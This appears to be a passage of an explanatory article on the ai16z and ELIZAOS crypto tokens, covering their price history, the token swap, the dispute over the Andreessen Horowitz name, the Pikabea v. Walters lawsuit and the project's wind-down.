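A dispute over a second token broke out the same week. ai16z had planned to launch a token named after its chatbot Eliza, but outsiders launched one first, called ai16zeliza. Walters then backed a rival, ELIZA, and said the outsiders had front-run his plans, according to The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw*. He added an airdrop, a handout of free tokens, for holders of ai16zeliza. The new token passed $80 million within an hour of its launch on 19 November, while the older one lost about 87%. Those figures come from a later lawsuit against Walters that was based partly on the episode.

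ai16z itself rose most steeply at the end of December. Lim's *AI16z Surpasses $1 Billion Market Cap as it Considers Memecoin Launchpad* reported that its market capitalization went from $1.01 billion to $1.5 billion on the 28th. Contributors had just released a proposal for a launchpad, a site where people create and sell new tokens. The market capitalization slipped to $1.3 billion the next day and then climbed to $1.7 billion, with the token's price at $1.57, about seven times its level a month earlier.

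The token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025. Most reports put its total value that day at $2.5 billion or $2.6 billion, though Bankless gave $2.8 billion. Squiffs (2025), in *AI Token Infrastructure Outperforms Agents and Memecoins*, reported a price of $2.01 and a value of $2.2 billion on the day of the peak, which implies about 1.1 billion tokens. At $2.47, those tokens would be worth $2.7 billion. The total value therefore moved by half a billion dollars within a day or so, and reported figures depended on the hour, the exchanges used and the number of tokens the data provider counted.

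### What buyers were paying for

The project's website listed the treasury at more than $25 million that month, so the token's market value was about 100 times the fund's holdings. The ratio had been about 50 in the first week and 38 in mid-December. Someone who bought $1,000 of the token at the peak got a claim on roughly $10 of assets, much of it in donated tokens.

Walters told Squiffs that the token's price was so far above the value of the fund's assets that holders wanted to know what would make the token itself worth more. He called fixing this his top priority.

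Many buyers seem to have wanted a stake in Eliza. Squiffs described money moving from tokens tied to single agents to tokens tied to software for building agents. GOAT, the coin linked to Truth Terminal, had fallen 53% from its high while ai16z more than tripled in a month. In December, Eliza was the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. By early January, more than 7,700 people had starred, or bookmarked, it.

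But Eliza was free, so a developer could build an agent with it and launch a token without donating to the DAO or buying ai16z tokens. Eliza's popularity would make those tokens valuable only if the project found something to charge for.

This is why the launchpad mattered so much to the price. *Discord Chats Compared to Proposal*, a summary of members' ideas, presents the launchpad as the main way to give the token value. It could charge a fee on each launch, require buyers in a sale to hold ai16z, and make ai16z the currency for trading new tokens. Contributors also discussed using income to buy and destroy tokens, and building a blockchain for AI agents with ai16z as its currency.

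Virtuals, a competitor that already had a launchpad, gives a rough idea of what the plan would have needed to earn. Bankless reported that Virtuals had taken in over $50 million in 90 days, or about $200 million a year. Its token was worth $5.2 billion at its high on 1 January, about 26 times that annual revenue. At the same multiple, ai16z's $2.6 billion value required about $100 million a year from a launchpad that did not exist yet, so buyers could have paid far too much even if they were right about Eliza.

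Others were betting only on the price. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, had begun offering perpetual contracts on ai16z, which let traders bet on the token without owning it. The contracts allowed up to 75 times leverage, so a trader could put up $100 to control a $7,500 position and lose the $100 if the price fell 1.3%. Such bets can push a rising price up faster, and they make a fall worse because exchanges close losing positions automatically. It is unclear how much of January's trading they account for.

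### a16z asks for a new name

By January, ai16z was worth more than $2 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm it was named after, did not control it and asked the project to change its name. The Block called this a request, while Castro and some others called it a demand.

Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, said on the *Unchained* podcast on 28 January that the firm "was not connected with AI16Z" and that the name had caused "a little bit of confusion," as quoted in ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. The confusion was greater than he suggested, since one explainer published in the fund's first days had named Andreessen as its founder. Andreessen's jokes about the fund had helped create the audience that was now confused, but a joke from one partner is hardly permission to use the firm's name for a fund.

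Walters had told the project's Discord about the new name, ElizaOS, on 26 January, according to Castro, and the name changed publicly on the 28th. The team presented the rebrand as an opportunity, writing on its website that it would remove "brand-associated risks" and free up stalled partnerships. In the same Q&A, the team answered "No" to the question "Am I in trouble?" and promised that neither the treasury nor the DAO's governance would change.

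The token, however, kept the name ai16z for another nine months, so buyers in the summer of 2025 were still getting a token named after a firm that had publicly disowned it.

### The fall

The token lost 39% in the eight days after its peak, more than two weeks before the name change, so the name dispute cannot explain the start of the collapse. According to ClaimDepot's summary of the later lawsuit, large holders sold millions of dollars' worth of the token from 3 January, and one trader had made a profit of $39 million by 11 January. By March the token was down 92%.

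Other AI tokens fell too, and DL News' *AI agent tokens drop 50% in weeks* put the sector's loss at almost half. That explains some of ai16z's decline, but a token priced at 100 times its assets had further to fall than most. Walters's sale of donated tokens at the end of January is also unlikely to have reassured investors.

These are the prices of the original AI16Z token:

| Date | Price | Approximate market capitalization |
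|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2024 | $0.80 | $800 million |
| 2 January 2025 (peak) | $2.47 | $2.7 billion |
| 10 January 2025 | $1.51 | $1.7 billion |
| March 2025 | $0.20 | $220 million |
| 25 September 2025 | $0.094 | $104 million |
| 21 October 2025 | $0.059 | $64 million |

The January and March 2025 rows apply the reported percentage falls to the peak price and assume 1.1 billion tokens.

The project eventually opened a launchpad, auto.fun. The team closed it in September 2025, according to a chat summary by ElizaOS, just as it announced that it would replace the token.

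### From AI16Z to ELIZAOS

Holders would swap each ai16z token for six of a new one, called elizaOS. In The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025), Walters said the project had "outgrown its experimental roots", with more than 50,000 agents built and projects using the software worth over $20 billion combined. The $20 billion is hard to believe, since Bankless had valued the entire AI agent sector at $17.5 billion near its January high. If it was true, little of that value had reached holders, whose token was worth $104 million.

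The team gave more practical reasons in Discord. According to a summary by ElizaOS, daos.fun could still create new ai16z tokens, and the team wanted to remove that power. It also wanted a token that worked on several blockchains and that more exchanges would list. These are decent reasons to issue a new token, but they don't justify giving existing holders only part of it, because a swap that left everyone's share unchanged would have solved the same problems.

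The total supply would go from 1.1 billion old tokens to 11 billion new ones. Existing holders would get 6.6 billion, or 60%, and the project would set aside the other 40%. According to ElizaOS, Walters told partners that the plan would improve the token's health and that 15% of the supply would go to private investors, locked for three years. The rest of the 40% was for the team, the foundation, trading liquidity and community projects.

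Someone who owned 1% of the old supply, or 11 million tokens, would have received 66 million new ones in the swap. Under the terms in ElizaOS (2025), the project also released 882 million extra tokens immediately for liquidity and exchange listings. This brought the circulating supply to about 7.48 billion and reduced the holder's share to 0.88%. The share would fall to 0.6% once the team had released all the tokens. For the stake to keep its value, the whole supply would then have to be worth 67% more than the old supply was.

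The terms describe the increase from 6.6 billion to 11 billion as "+40%", but it is 67%. The share of the final total that went to others is 40%.

Holders lost value in the swap because they received only six of every ten new tokens. Bankless called the other four a 40% "tithe" and pointed out that the project had still not explained what the new token was for. Some holders worried instead about the price per token. One calculated in Discord that six times as many tokens would cut it from about 5.9 cents to just under 1 cent. The calculation was correct, but the lower price would not itself cause a loss, since each holder would also have six times as many tokens.

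The plan also kept changing. In a chat summary on 1 October, ElizaOS put the increase in supply at only 20%. Eight days later, the plan was for four in every ten tokens to be new. The swap was due to start on 21 October but began on 6 November. In October the team had told members that it would not take a snapshot, a record of who held what at a given moment, but it took one on 11 November. Only tokens that people held at 11:40 UTC that day could be swapped, and only from the same wallet.

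Anyone who bought AI16Z after the snapshot could not convert it to its successor, ELIZAOS. According to Kraken's *Notice of AI16Z migration* (2025), the exchange gave eligible customers six ELIZAOS in December for every AI16Z they held in the snapshot and left their old tokens in place, after which the two tokens had separate prices.

The project's earlier assurance that only a DAO vote could create more ai16z applied to the old token and did not prevent the launch of a new one with a larger supply. More of the new token could also be minted. The team said in December that the Chainlink service that moved the token between blockchains required this.

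### The fund's year runs out

The fund's term ended on 24 October 2025, three days after the swap should have started. Under the daos.fun rules, holders should then have received their payout and the right to redeem their tokens. There is no sign that they got either. On 26 October, members of the project's Discord asked when they could swap their tokens, and ElizaOS's summary contains nothing about a payout.

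Holders may not have missed redemption, because selling was a better deal. A treasury of $25 million divided among 1.1 billion tokens comes to 2.3 cents each, and the tokens were still selling for almost 6 cents. By October the treasury was probably much smaller, because the project had been spending it and the donated tokens had presumably lost value along with everything else.

That changed quickly. By late December, members were valuing all 11 billion new tokens at about $22 million, or 1.2 cents for six, according to ElizaOS. The right to redeem would have put a floor under the price, but it lapsed shortly before redeeming became worthwhile.

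### Pikabea v. Walters

On 12 April 2026, Walters announced that his company, Eliza Labs, was closing. He blamed a worsening market, missed revenue targets and a treasury heading toward zero, according to ElizaOS (2026). Days later, the law firm Burwick Law sued Walters, the company, the DAO and Sebastian Quinn-Watson in federal court in New York. Reports of the filing date range from 16 to 21 April.

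The plaintiff, Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain, wanted to represent everyone who had bought the token since its launch. His lawyers counted at least 3,945 wallets with losses. He brought six claims, for deceptive practices and false advertising under New York and California law, negligent misrepresentation, and unjust enrichment. None was for securities fraud. He asked for triple damages and a court order treating the project's crypto as money held for investors.

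Pikabea's central allegation was that Walters and others had sold ai16z as an autonomous AI fund while running it by hand. The public evidence supports this about the fund's money, since people controlled the treasury and no record shows AI Marc picking an investment. The allegation is weaker if it also covers the agent's posts, which software probably wrote.

He also alleged that the defendants had used the firm's name and Andreessen's without permission to make the project look credible. They could have answered that the name was an obvious parody and that the website disclaimed any connection. But some published accounts were confused about who had founded the fund, which shows that not everyone recognized the parody.

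The allegations of insider selling are harder to judge. Pikabea's lawyers pointed to a wallet they linked to an ai16z partner known as "Logan", and alleged that its owner sold just before Walters announced the ELIZA token in November 2024. They said Walters had been working on that token for at least two weeks while telling the public there would be no new coin. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* adds three alleged insider sales near the peak, worth about $2.5 million, $2.5 million and $4.8 million. If the wallet was Logan's, the timing looks suspicious. Selling near the peak is much weaker evidence, because plenty of outsiders did the same. Castro notes that these claims concern other people's wallets and do not show whether Walters himself made any money.

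Pikabea's last allegation was that the swap had moved 40% of the supply to insiders with no prior public disclosure. The 40% matches the project's own terms, although "insiders" is a stretch for tokens meant for trading liquidity. The claim about disclosure is doubtful, because The Block had published the six-for-one ratio in September and the team was discussing the split in Discord about four weeks before the swap began. However, holders did not learn who the private investors were.

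The case ended in dismissals in July 2026 without a court ruling on any of this, and on 4 August Walters revealed a settlement. In a post quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), he called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. He said it had given the rest of its treasury and all its money to a group of holders whom Burwick represented.

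The settlement amount is not public, and neither is whether the other holders will get anything. The settlement is also little evidence of who was right. A project that is nearly out of money has good reason to settle even a weak case, because legal fees would use up what is left whether it won or lost.

### "The token is dead"

The foundation responsible for the token lasted a few months longer than the company. In late April a core developer told members that it still had funds, according to ElizaOS. The settlement used up those funds. "The token is dead. Completely," Walters wrote in August, adding that the foundation was winding down. He told holders to expect no more support or buybacks, and said that he owned none of the tokens. He said he would continue Eliza as open-source software and never again attach a token to it.

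Headlines about the tokens' remaining value tended to confuse the two. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* reported that a token once worth $2.5 billion was now worth about $305,000. That figure was for the old AI16Z, which still traded after the swap had closed. ELIZAOS, the token Walters called dead, was worth about $2.1 million.

Someone who put $1,000 into ai16z at the peak got about 405 tokens. If they swapped them in time, they had about 2,430 ELIZAOS in August 2026, worth between 45 and 70 cents depending on how many tokens were in circulation. If they missed the snapshot or the deadline, their original tokens were worth 11 cents.
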